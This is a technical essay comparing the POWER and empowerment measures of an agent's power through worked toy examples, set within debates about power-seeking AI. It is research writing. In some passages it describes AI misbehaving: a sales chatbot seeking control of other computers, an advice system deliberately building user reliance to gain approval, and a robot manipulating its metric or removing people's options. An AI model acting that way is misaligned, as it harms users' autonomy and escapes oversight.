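Empowerment is designed to leave out differences the agent can't sense. Salge and colleagues describe it as a measure of both an agent's control over its environment and its ability to sense that control. They expect evolution to select against an ability whose effects the organism can't perceive, because such an ability is inefficient. An analyst can ignore the sensor and calculate empowerment from the full state of the world. In *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, Takahashi and Hayashi (2026) call this "state empowerment" to distinguish it from "observation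 empowerment", and ask researchers to say when they use it. State empowerment is 2 bits for the four rooms, so it ranks the agents in the same order as POWER does when each room has a separate reward.

A sensor can also fail to distinguish the states in which the agent has to choose. Suppose two lifts look identical, but the buttons for the roof and the cellar are swapped in one of them. A passenger who knows which lift it is has 1 bit of empowerment, but one who thinks both are equally likely has none, like the agent that had to choose its buttons before seeing the light.

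Salge and colleagues also cover the cases in between, where the agent has partial knowledge, which they call a context. Suppose a sign in the lift identifies the wiring correctly nine times in ten. Each button then does what the passenger expects 90 per cent of the time, so the passenger has 0.53 bits of empowerment.

POWER is 2/3 in both lifts whatever the passenger knows, because policies depend on the true state. The passenger who can't tell the lifts apart would expect 1/2, and the one with the sign would expect 0.63. POWER would give these figures only if we defined the state as what the passenger sees instead of which lift it is.

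### Differences that arise by chance

Suppose someone can take a holiday at the beach or in a city. In either place, the weather is equally likely to be sunny or rainy for the whole stay. The holidaymaker can't choose the weather but can see which of the four possible outcomes has happened.

The menu is the same as the earlier choice between two coin tosses, so empowerment is 1 bit, as it would be without the weather. In general, empowerment doesn't change when an outcome splits into visible variants if the agent's action doesn't affect which variant occurs.

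POWER does change if each of the four outcomes has its own reward. With uniform independent rewards, the mean rewards at the beach and in the city differ by 7/30 on average, whereas two single draws differ by 1/3 on average. POWER is 1/2 plus half the average difference, so it falls from 2/3 to 37/60, or about 0.617.

At the slippery *wait* state, where each action leads to the wrong outcome one time in ten, POWER is 0.633 and empowerment is 0.531 bits. This state has more POWER than the choice of holiday but only about half as much empowerment, so the two measures rank the states in opposite orders. The states would have equal POWER if the slippery state's error rate rose to 15 per cent.

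The effect grows with the number of variants. In the table, all the variants at a destination are equally likely. The last column gives the error rate that would reduce the POWER of a choice between two single outcomes to the same value.

| Variants at each destination | Empowerment (bits) | POWER | Equivalent error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.667 | 0% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.617 | 15% |
| 4 | 1 | 0.582 | 25% |
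| 10 | 1 | 0.552 | 35% |
| 100 | 1 | 0.516 | 45% |

With many variants, each destination's average reward is close to 1/2, so it hardly matters where the holidaymaker goes. The option value is close to zero even though the holidaymaker still fully controls the destination.

Real outcomes have a huge number of chance details, such as the shapes of the clouds and the number plates of passing cars. If these details give every outcome the same number of variants, they shrink the differences in POWER between states but needn't change the states' order. The order can change when chance adds more variants in some places than in others, as in the comparison of the holidaymaker with the agent at the slippery state.

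The drop doesn't depend on the uniform distribution. Let w and x be the rewards for sun and rain at the beach, and y and z the rewards for sun and rain in the city. Then

max((w + x)/2, (y + z)/2) ≤ ½ max(w, y) + ½ max(x, z).

The right-hand side is the reward the holidaymaker would expect if they could choose a destination after seeing the forecast. If all four rewards are drawn independently from the same distribution, the average of the right-hand side equals the POWER of a choice between two single outcomes. The two sides differ whenever the beach is better in one kind of weather and the city is better in the other. Unless the reward is always the same number, this sometimes happens, so POWER falls.

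Single-goal rewards create no such conflict, because at most one of the four outcomes has any value. As with the coin tosses, POWER is then the same as for a sure choice between two outcomes, which is 2/K in a world with K states. The slippery state has a POWER of 1.8/K, so POWER and empowerment rank the three states in the same order.

We can also remove the drop by giving both variants at a destination the same reward. POWER then returns to 2/3, which is the right answer for someone who doesn't care about the weather. Empowerment is also right for that person, and we don't have to specify that the weather is irrelevant.

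### A board of useless switches

Empowerment does much worse when the agent controls the irrelevant details. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out that people care whether a room is clean but not where each dust particle is. Someone who could move every particle separately would have enormous empowerment, nearly all of it useless.

For example, a person stands in a hall with four rooms leading off it and wants to enter one of them. Whoever enters a room stays there. The hall also has a board with seven switches that do nothing except change position. A robot can either lock the doors and leave the switches working, or open the doors and lock the switches. The person then has three steps to act.

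With the switches working, the person can flip any one of the seven switches or do nothing at each of the three steps. That makes 8³ = 512 possible histories, so empowerment is 9 bits. With the doors open, the person can enter one of four rooms at any of the three steps or stay in the hall throughout. That makes 13 histories, or 3.70 bits. A robot that maximised the person's empowerment would therefore lock the doors, which would keep the person out of every room, even though they are certain to reach the right one when the doors are open.

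Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use the version of empowerment that counts the whole history, which makes the gap larger but doesn't cause the reversal. If we count only the final states, the person can leave up to three of the seven switches flipped, which gives 1 + 7 + 21 + 35 = 64 arrangements, or 6 bits. With the doors open, there are five final positions, or 2.32 bits. Letting the person see each result before choosing the next action wouldn't change these counts, because every action has a certain result.

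More switches make the problem worse. For N rooms, m switches and T steps, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compare T log₂ (m + 1) bits for the switches with log₂ (NT + 1) bits for the doors. They prove that the switches score higher if there are at least N + 1 of them, and that the gap has no upper limit. They note that their comparison covers the person's empowerment only in the starting state. A robot that added up empowerment over all the states it expected to pass through might rank its two options differently.

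### Does POWER avoid this?

POWER is about goals, but whether it leads to the correct choice depends on how we distribute rewards over the states. A complete state includes the person's position and the board's arrangement, so there are 5 × 128 = 640 states. We can treat the robot's choice as a fixed part of the environment and calculate the person's POWER in the hall.

Suppose the rewards of all 640 states are independent and uniform. With the doors open, the person goes straight to the best of five positions and stays there, so POWER is 5/6, or 0.833, at every discount rate. With the switches working, the person can have any of eight arrangements within one step, counting the present one, and keep it, so POWER is at least 8/9, or 0.889. As γ approaches 1, the delay in reaching the best of all 128 arrangements matters less, and POWER rises towards 128/129, or 0.992. POWER, like empowerment,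 is now higher with the useless switches than with the open doors at every discount rate.

Single-goal rewards on all 640 states don't solve the problem. At γ = 1, POWER is 128/640 with the switches and 5/640 with the doors. POWER gives the sensible answer only if the rewards don't depend on the switches' positions. For example, if one of the four rooms is worth 1 and everywhere else is worth 0, POWER is 1 with the doors open and 0 with the doors locked.

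Between these extremes, we can ask how much the details would have to matter. Suppose each position has a value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, each arrangement of the board has another such value, and the reward is

value of position + w × value of arrangement.

At γ = 1, a person with the doors open has a POWER of 5/6 + w/2, because they can choose the best position but can't change the board. A person with the switches working has a POWER of 1/2 + 128w/129, because they can choose the best arrangement but can't change position. Working switches therefore give more POWER than open doors only if w is above about 0.68. Adding more switches could not lower this threshold below 2/3, because the best arrangement cannot be worth more than 1.

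So if people care less than two-thirds as much about the board as about their position, POWER favours the doors however many switches there are. Empowerment doesn't limit the effect of adding switches in this way, because each one counts as much as any other difference the person can see.

### A state that records every action

On an internet forum, a user called ofer used the idea of irrelevant details to challenge POWER as a whole. Suppose a student writes about everything they do in "a blog that no one reads", and we include the text of the blog in the state. Every state then records all the student's past actions, and the argument continues as follows:

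1. Each action adds a different entry to the blog, so different actions always lead to different states.
2. Two different histories can never lead to the same state, because the blog would differ.
3. From any state, the possible futures therefore form a tree that branches in the same way, with one branch for each available action.
4. If every state's reward is an independent draw from the same distribution, all these trees offer the same expected best result, so every state has the same POWER.

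This makes the student's POWER the same in prison as anywhere else, because a prisoner who only chooses which wall to look at still produces a different blog each time.

Turner and colleagues define POWER only for environments with finitely many states, so the blog has to end at some point. All states with the same number of entries left then have the same POWER. With two actions and ten entries left, POWER is 1,024/1,025 at γ = 1, even for an agent in a prison cell.

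The argument also requires that actions have deterministic results, or at least that chance affects every state in the same way. We can see this by adding a record of one action to three states from the candy game. In each state, the agent presses one of two buttons, and the final state shows both the outcome and the button pressed. The POWER figures assume uniform independent rewards on all the final states.

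| | Empowerment, no record | POWER, no record | Empowerment, record visible | POWER, with record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Candy* (dead end) | 0 | 0.500 | 1 | 0.667 |
| *Wait*, 10% error | 0.531 | 0.633 | 1 | 0.651 |
| *Wait*, no error | 1 | 0.667 | 1 | 0.667 |

Without noise, the record makes the dead end as good as a real choice, as ofer's argument predicts. But the dead end now has more POWER than the slippery state. Each button at the slippery state can lead to either of two final states, and the agent can't choose which, so it has the same disadvantage as the holidaymaker.

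Empowerment changes even more if the agent's sensor shows the record, because the final reading then identifies every action. With b buttons, n-step empowerment is therefore n log₂ b bits in every state, with or without noise. This is the highest possible value, and because every state gets the same score, empowerment is useless for choosing between them. If the sensor doesn't show the record, empowerment doesn't change. An agent's memory of its own actions would have the same effect as a visible record, so an analyst who wants a useful score has to exclude that memory from the sensor reading.

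### Can we choose the states as we like?

In *MDPs are not subjective*, Turner quotes the blog argument and replies that we can't choose the states arbitrarily. Someone who builds an agent has to decide what information it receives and which actions it can take. These decisions, together with how the environment works, determine the Markov decision process.

Turner's example is Pac-Man. For a patient player, most reward functions favour avoiding the ghost, because being caught leads to a single game-over state, while staying alive keeps many other states within reach. If that one state were really five googolplex different states that look the same to us, most reward functions would favour being caught at once, because that would give the player an enormous choice of endings. (A googolplex is 1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros.) Turner accepts this, but says that no ordinary version of the game has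 these extra states, which we can check by looking at how the program represents states.

A commenter on the forum version, *MDP models are determined by the agent architecture and the environmental dynamics*, objected that this only moves the subjective choice to the design of the agent. The commenter suggested a version of Pac-Man in which the only states are the start, being caught, and living happily ever after. Staying alive and being caught would then each lead to one final state, so staying alive would have no more POWER. Turner replied that there needn't be a single correct encoding, and that to predict what real agents will do, we should apply the theory to each encoding their designers might use. He thought it plausible that the choice of encoding would make little difference in practice, but didn't claim to have shown this.

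Turner's answer works for predicting a particular agent's behaviour, because its inputs are matters of fact. It doesn't determine which rewards to place on the states. If the agent receives a record of its actions, the record belongs in the state, but that doesn't mean anyone's goals depend on it. With rewards that ignore the record, POWER returns to the 0.500, 0.633 and 0.667 shown in the table above.

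In the same discussion, Ofer gave an example where this matters, a sales chatbot whose state is the full text of a conversation, including any messages it sends after the customer has closed the window. The chatbot can always add another message, so under independent rewards its POWER never changes. Turner agreed, and said that most goals over such texts don't favour any particular message. Ofer argued that a more specific goal, getting as much money as possible from the customer, could favour messages that gave the chatbot control over other computers. Such a goal gives the same reward to a vast number of different texts, which independent rewards almost never do.

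### Which differences count

For empowerment, two states count as different if the agent's sensors can tell them apart. To compare how much control different machines achieve per unit of energy, Takahashi and Hayashi require researchers to report the sensor's resolution and keep it the same for all the machines. Otherwise, a machine on a one-metre track with 1-centimetre resolution would score higher (6.6 bits) than one on a two-metre track with 10-centimetre resolution (4.3 bits), although the second can go twice as far.

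POWER can reflect only the differences that the state space distinguishes, and the reward distribution determines which of those matter. If each position that a machine can sense is a state with its own independent, uniformly distributed reward, POWER is 0.990 for the short track and 0.952 for the long one. A fair comparison using POWER therefore also requires describing both tracks at the same resolution. The reward distribution can correct a description that is too detailed by giving the same reward to states that differ only in irrelevant ways, but it can't correct one that is too coarse, because a single state can't have two rewards.

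We can correct empowerment in a similar way by changing the sensor. In the hall with the switches, if the sensor detects only the person's position, empowerment is 0 bits with the doors locked and still 3.70 bits with them open, so opening them now increases empowerment. But to choose this sensor, we have to know that people care about the rooms and not the switches, and empowerment was supposed to work without such information about goals.

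## What does each measure assume about the agent and its goals?

Anyone using either measure must first choose the goals, sensors or actions that go into it. Critics have objected to the distribution of goals in POWER and to the absence of goals in empowerment. Both measures also assume that the agent uses every option perfectly, which people rarely do.

### Four requirements for a measure of power

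Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, studies an AI system that can only give advice. A driver may begin by checking an assistant's directions, but a year later follow every turn and be unable to find the route alone. The driver's goals haven't changed, but the assistant now largely determines where the car goes. To describe this loss, Oberman looks for a measure of power that meets four requirements:

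- It doesn't depend on a distribution over reward functions, because the person has only one set of goals.
- It tracks the ability to make outcomes different, not how valuable the available outcomes already are.
- It gives the adviser zero power when its messages have no effect, and the power of an agent acting directly when the person always obeys.
- It allows subtraction, so that one number shows how much less the person attains than they could have at the start.

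Oberman criticizes POWER because it requires a distribution over goals and doesn't distinguish control from luck. Empowerment has neither problem, but a loss of empowerment, measured in bits, doesn't show how much less the person can attain by their own standards. Oberman therefore uses empowerment only as a sanity check.

Moving from the reliable *wait* state to the slippery one, where each action goes wrong one time in ten, lowers empowerment by 0.47 bits whatever the person values. The loss in expected reward is 0.1 for someone who values chocolate at 1 and the hug at 0, but only 0.01 for someone who values them at 0.6 and 0.5. POWER with uniform rewards falls by 0.033, which matches neither loss. But the definition of POWER also allows a distribution that puts all its probability on one reward function. If we know the person's goals, we can use their reward function and get the correct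 loss. The score then no longer measures how many options the person has, because one good outcome is enough for a high value.

Oberman also considers comparing states without a distribution. One state is at least as powerful as another if the agent can do at least as well from it under every possible utility function. This is a partial order, so it leaves some pairs unranked. For example, a wealthy person who can't leave the house and a poor person who can travel may each have an advantage the other lacks. Any measure that never falls when an agent gains options must respect this order, although it may score two states equally when the order ranks one higher, as empowerment does for the vending machine's third button.

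Taken literally, though, the order never ranks two different states in the same environment. An agent already in a state can spend more discounted time there than an agent that has to travel to it first, so each state is better for an agent that wants to be there. This doesn't affect Oberman's results, which compare the same state under different levels of influence. To compare different states, we have to leave out the present moment, as POWER does.

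In the one-step setting, the order then reduces to the earlier test of whether one menu contains the other. With two outcomes and two actions, if we draw the endpoints of both menus' ranges uniformly at random, one range contains the other a third of the time. The order avoids assumptions about goals, but in the other two-thirds of cases it doesn't rank the menus, so the agent can't use it to choose between them.

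### Does POWER confuse control with luck?

Oberman's example of luck is a state where the agent receives high rewards whatever it does. The state has high POWER even though the agent controls nothing. This can happen only if some outcomes have higher average rewards than others, so it can't happen when every state's reward comes from the same distribution.

We can test this with the noisy states from earlier. In X, one action is certain to produce A. X′ is X with A and B swapped. In Y, both actions are 80 per cent reliable. Suppose again that the goal is A 65 per cent of the time and B otherwise. The table compares POWER with the best an agent could do if it had to act before learning its goal.

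| | POWER | Best without knowing the goal | Option value |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.825 | 0.650 | 0.175 |
| X′ | 0.675 | 0.500 | 0.175 |
| Y | 0.800 | 0.590 | 0.210 |

Subtracting the value available without a choice removes X's advantage over its mirror image, which came only from the popularity of A.

The subtraction also puts Y above both X and X′, and it does so whenever some goals favour A and others favour B. Let δ be the difference between the two actions' chances of producing A, and let x and y be the rewards of A and B. Then

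option value = δ × min(E[max(x − y, 0)], E[max(y − x, 0)]).

The second factor depends only on the rewards, so the state with the larger δ always has the higher option value. Since δ is 0.6 at Y and 0.5 at X and X′, removing luck doesn't bring POWER closer to empowerment, which ranks both above Y.

The correction has a drawback, because option value can fall when an agent gains an option. A choice between two outcomes with independent, uniform rewards has an option value of 1/6. If we add a third outcome with a reward of 1 under every goal, the agent will always choose it, so learning the goal first doesn't help. The option value therefore falls to zero, and an agent that sought option value would avoid gaining the third option.

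Oberman's own working measure is also partly affected by luck. It is the value a person can guarantee under their original goals, so a single outcome worth 0.9 scores higher than a choice between outcomes worth 0.6 and 0.3. Oberman compares a person's later position with their initial one, which cancels any good luck they started with. But if a storm floods their house, the damage counts as a loss of power even if they have never followed any advice.

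### Where does the distribution come from?

The objection to a prior over goals appeared earlier in the debate about power-seeking AI. Oberman cites the philosophers David Thorstad and Christian Tarsney for the criticism that the power-seeking theorems are general only because of their assumptions about which goals are likely. Thorstad made his case in *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show* (2024). In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney raised the objection that options can't always be ranked by power without information about final goals. The noisy states example supports this objection, since X gives more to an agent that wants A and Y gives more to one that wants B.

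The "most" theorems partly address this, because they compare all the ways of reassigning rewards to states instead of relying on one distribution. They can also rank many pairs that Oberman's partial order can't, such as a choice of three permanent rooms and a choice of two others, because they don't require the higher-ranked state to be at least as good for every goal.

But the theorems count every reassignment equally, which is an assumption too. In the earlier example, the first flat has more POWER than the dead end in four of the six ways of assigning rewards of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 to the dead end and the two flats. If the dead end represents a machine switching itself off, and its designers want it to do so after finishing a job, they will give the dead end the 0.9. The dead end has more POWER in both of the assignments that do this. If designers choose one of these two more than half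 of the time, the dead end will usually have more POWER than the first flat.

Turner and colleagues note that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but add that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. Their theorems don't establish this claim about designers and real environments.

Turner raises a more basic problem in a 2023 note criticising his own earlier picture of reward functions. Training with a reward function changes how a system behaves, but the system needn't end up with that reward as its goal. If it doesn't, even a perfect record of the rewards designers use wouldn't give us the distribution of trained systems' goals.

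These criticisms mainly affect predictions. Someone comparing how much freedom two positions offer can use the distribution to state which goals should count, without claiming that anyone has them. Two people who disagree about which goals matter may rank the positions differently, but their disagreement will be visible in the formula.

Oberman accepts that without a distribution over goals, one cannot claim that power-seeking is common across them, and argues instead from one narrow goal, that of an adviser that wants its user's approval. Making the user more reliant lowers approval slightly now but brings more of it later. In one worked example, the adviser's best policy never builds up reliance in sessions of 15 rounds, but does in sessions of 16.

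### The choices behind empowerment

Empowerment doesn't need a distribution over goals, but an analyst still has to choose the horizon, the sensors and the actions. The choice of actions matters just as much as the other two. In the earlier examples, a longer horizon reversed the ranking of two hotel lobbies, and a colour sensor reversed the ranking of two sets of rooms.

Suppose a free person can stay put or step in any of four directions, while a prisoner can only stay put. One-step empowerment is 2.32 bits for the free person and 0 for the prisoner. Both also have a pencil and a blank page they can see, which this model leaves out. Adding 26 actions, one for writing each letter on the page, gives the free person 31 possible outcomes (4.95 bits) and the prisoner 27 (4.75 bits). The gap shrinks from 2.32 bits to 0.20, although neither person's situation has changed.

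POWER also needs a list of actions and a list of states, and it uses a discount rate in place of the horizon. Unlike empowerment, it needs a reward distribution too, but this can correct for a poor choice of the other inputs. For example, if rewards depend only on where the person is, one-step POWER with uniform rewards is 5/6 for the free person and 1/2 for the prisoner, with or without the pencils.

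For a robot with a fixed set of motors and cameras, the actions and sensors are known and only the horizon has to be chosen, so empowerment needs much less guesswork than POWER does. A person, however, can do thousands of things in a minute and notice many of the results, so any manageable list leaves most of them out. Whoever writes the list will usually include the actions that seem important, which introduces unstated assumptions about goals.

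### Options the agent can't find

The prisoner and the free person know what their actions do, unlike someone choosing a lottery ticket. Turner and colleagues point out that a policy exists under which that person picks the winning ticket, but it seems wrong to say that the person has the power to win the lottery. They explore this problem in an appendix, using an environment we can picture as a building.

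At the entrance, half of the actions lead to a left hall and half to a right hall. In the left hall, half of the actions lead to room 1 and half to room 2. In the right hall, one action leads to room 3, one leads to room 4, and all the others lead to room 5. Once the agent enters a room, it never leaves. The number of available actions is 1 followed by ten billion zeros, so an agent that learns by trial and error will practically never find rooms 3 and 4.

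Turner and colleagues score a limited agent by replacing the optimal policy for each reward function with the best policy the agent knows. They follow the agent through three stages, with γ = 1. At first it knows nothing and acts at random, so its POWER at the entrance is the average of one draw. It then learns how to reach every room except 3 and 4, and its POWER is the expected best of three draws. Once it knows the whole building, its POWER is the expected best of five.

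The table gives the values for uniform rewards and adds the two halls. It also gives what the agent's empowerment would be if we counted only what it knows how to do, over two steps from the entrance and one step from each hall.

| What the agent knows | POWER: entrance | Left hall | Right hall | Empowerment: entrance | Left hall | Right hall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
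| All but rooms 3 and 4 | 0.750 | 0.667 | 0.500 | 1.58 | 1 | 0 |
| Everything | 0.833 | 0.667 | 0.750 | 2.32 | 1 | 1.58 |

The standard versions of both measures give the values in the last row regardless of what the agent knows, and rank the right hall above the left. When the measures account for the agent's knowledge, both rank the left hall higher for an agent that hasn't found rooms 3 and 4. Both standard rankings can therefore be wrong in the same way when the agent's knowledge is limited.

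It also separates information from control. The agent that knows nothing ends up in rooms 1 and 2 a quarter of the time each, and almost always in room 5 otherwise. An observer who knows the building can learn 1.5 bits about the agent's actions from the room it reaches. But the agent does no better at its goal than chance, because it doesn't know which action leads where.

This matters even when the options are less well hidden. With only 1,000 actions, an agent that tried 100 of them at random in the right hall, starting again each time, would find room 3 or room 4 only about 18 per cent of the time. An agent with a map would find both at once. Turner and colleagues note that a limited agent can gain power by learning as well as by moving to a better state.

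### When the buttons do the wrong thing

An agent may also know its options but be mistaken about how to use them. Suppose a remote control has a button for each of two films. Each button plays its film nine times in ten and otherwise brings up an error screen. Someone then swaps the wiring, so each button plays the other film. A viewer who keeps pressing the old buttons never gets the film they want.

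Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use these numbers to test goal revelation, the information that the outcome carries about the person's goal. It stays at 0.9 bits after the swap, because an observer can infer the intended film just as well from the wrong one. The chance of success falls from 90 per cent to zero, and their lower bound falls from 0.531 bits to zero. They also prove that, in general, any rearrangement that moves every goal to a different outcome can remove all success without changing goal revelation.

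The same is true of empowerment. Swapping the buttons renames them but leaves the menu unchanged, so the capacity remains 0.9 bits. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues credit Reddy, Levine and Dragan (2022) with the similar point that shuffling keyboard controls doesn't change how much information a user's commands carry about the next state.

Standard POWER misses the failure too, because an optimal agent would press the other button and the score wouldn't change. POWER reveals the problem only if we keep the viewer's policy fixed when the wiring changes, which the version for imperfect agents lets us do. The last row of the table includes the error screen as a third outcome with its own reward.

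| | Original wiring | Swapped, old habits | Swapped, after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empowerment (bits) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| POWER, one film is the goal | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 |
| POWER, uniform independent rewards | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.65 |

With uniform rewards, the viewer with old habits does worse than someone who presses buttons at random, who would score 0.5.

The right figure depends on how quickly people can adapt. Someone would notice that two buttons had been swapped after getting one wrong film, so the standard scores would soon be correct again. A keyboard with 26 shuffled letters would take much longer to learn, and a driver whose steering suddenly reverses at high speed may not have time to adapt.

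Reddy and colleagues address this by also favouring interfaces where the user's commands depend closely on the situation. This assumes that people press buttons more randomly when an interface confuses them, but our viewer presses the wrong button every time. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prefer to measure how often people attain their goals, which detects the swap without that assumption.

### Allowing for mistakes

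To measure human power, Heitzig and Potham model what a person would do if they had each possible goal, and calculate how likely that behaviour is to achieve it. The model can include what the person knows about an AI system's actions, what social norms lead them to expect from others, and the mistakes they tend to make. It leaves out the person's current goals, which Heitzig and Potham regard as changeable and impossible to identify with certainty.

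The score's main advantage is that it counts help that the standard measures ignore. Suppose a robot puts up a sign in the right hall showing which actions lead to rooms 3 and 4. Standard POWER and empowerment don't change, because both are calculated as if the person already knew this. With this score, if someone who knew only about room 5 can now choose among all three rooms, their POWER in the hall rises from 0.5 to 0.75. Heitzig and Potham therefore expect a system that increases their metric to have a reason to communicate well.

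Heitzig and Potham's preference for reliable success has its clearest effect in the earlier example with 32 outcomes. An agent with four certain outcomes has the same single-goal POWER as one that can aim at any of the 32 but succeeds only one time in eight. With the exponent of 2 that they suggest, the first agent scores as if it could reliably attain four goals, and the second as if it could reliably attain half of one.

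This seems right for someone who has to make plans, because a plan with several steps needs each of them to work. If three steps each succeed one time in eight, all three will succeed in only one of 512 attempts on average. But for someone with one rare goal, such as finding a treatment for an unusual disease, a one-in-eight chance of reaching it may matter more than four guaranteed outcomes they have no use for.

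The metric still depends on a list of possible goals, which it weights equally, so the choice of list acts largely as a prior. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn that a robot maximising such a score could manipulate the choice of list, and that guarantees based on a model of human behaviour apply to real people only as far as the model is accurate. If the model exaggerates how often people choose badly, the robot may get a higher score by taking away options that they would have used well.

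### When someone else can interfere

POWER and empowerment also treat everyone else's behaviour as a fixed part of the environment. Oberman instead asks what a person could still secure if an adviser tried to stop them.

Suppose a person chooses between A and B, but one time in five follows an adviser's suggestion in place of their own choice. A helpful adviser always suggests what the person has already chosen. A stubborn one always suggests B, and a contrary one always suggests the opposite of the person's choice. With uniform independent rewards, the scores are:

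| Adviser | Empowerment (bits) | POWER |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 1.000 | 0.667 |
| Stubborn | 0.618 | 0.633 |
| Contrary | 0.278 | 0.600 |

The person relies on advice equally often in every row, so Oberman's measure gives all three rows the same guarantee, an 80 per cent chance of the outcome the person prefers. This is the chance they have with the contrary adviser. Oberman relates this to the republican idea of freedom, which holds that a person is unfree if someone else has the power to interfere at will, even if that power is never used. The helpful adviser takes nothing away from the person now, but the person would have no defence if its advice changed.

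Oberman measures the adviser's own power by how far its messages could move the person from what they would otherwise do. This measure counts the ability to ruin someone's plans as much as the ability to improve them, which makes sense for measuring a threat. But the guarantee can be too pessimistic about ordinary life. A patient who follows a good doctor's advice one time in five gets the same score as someone who follows a swindler's advice just as often.
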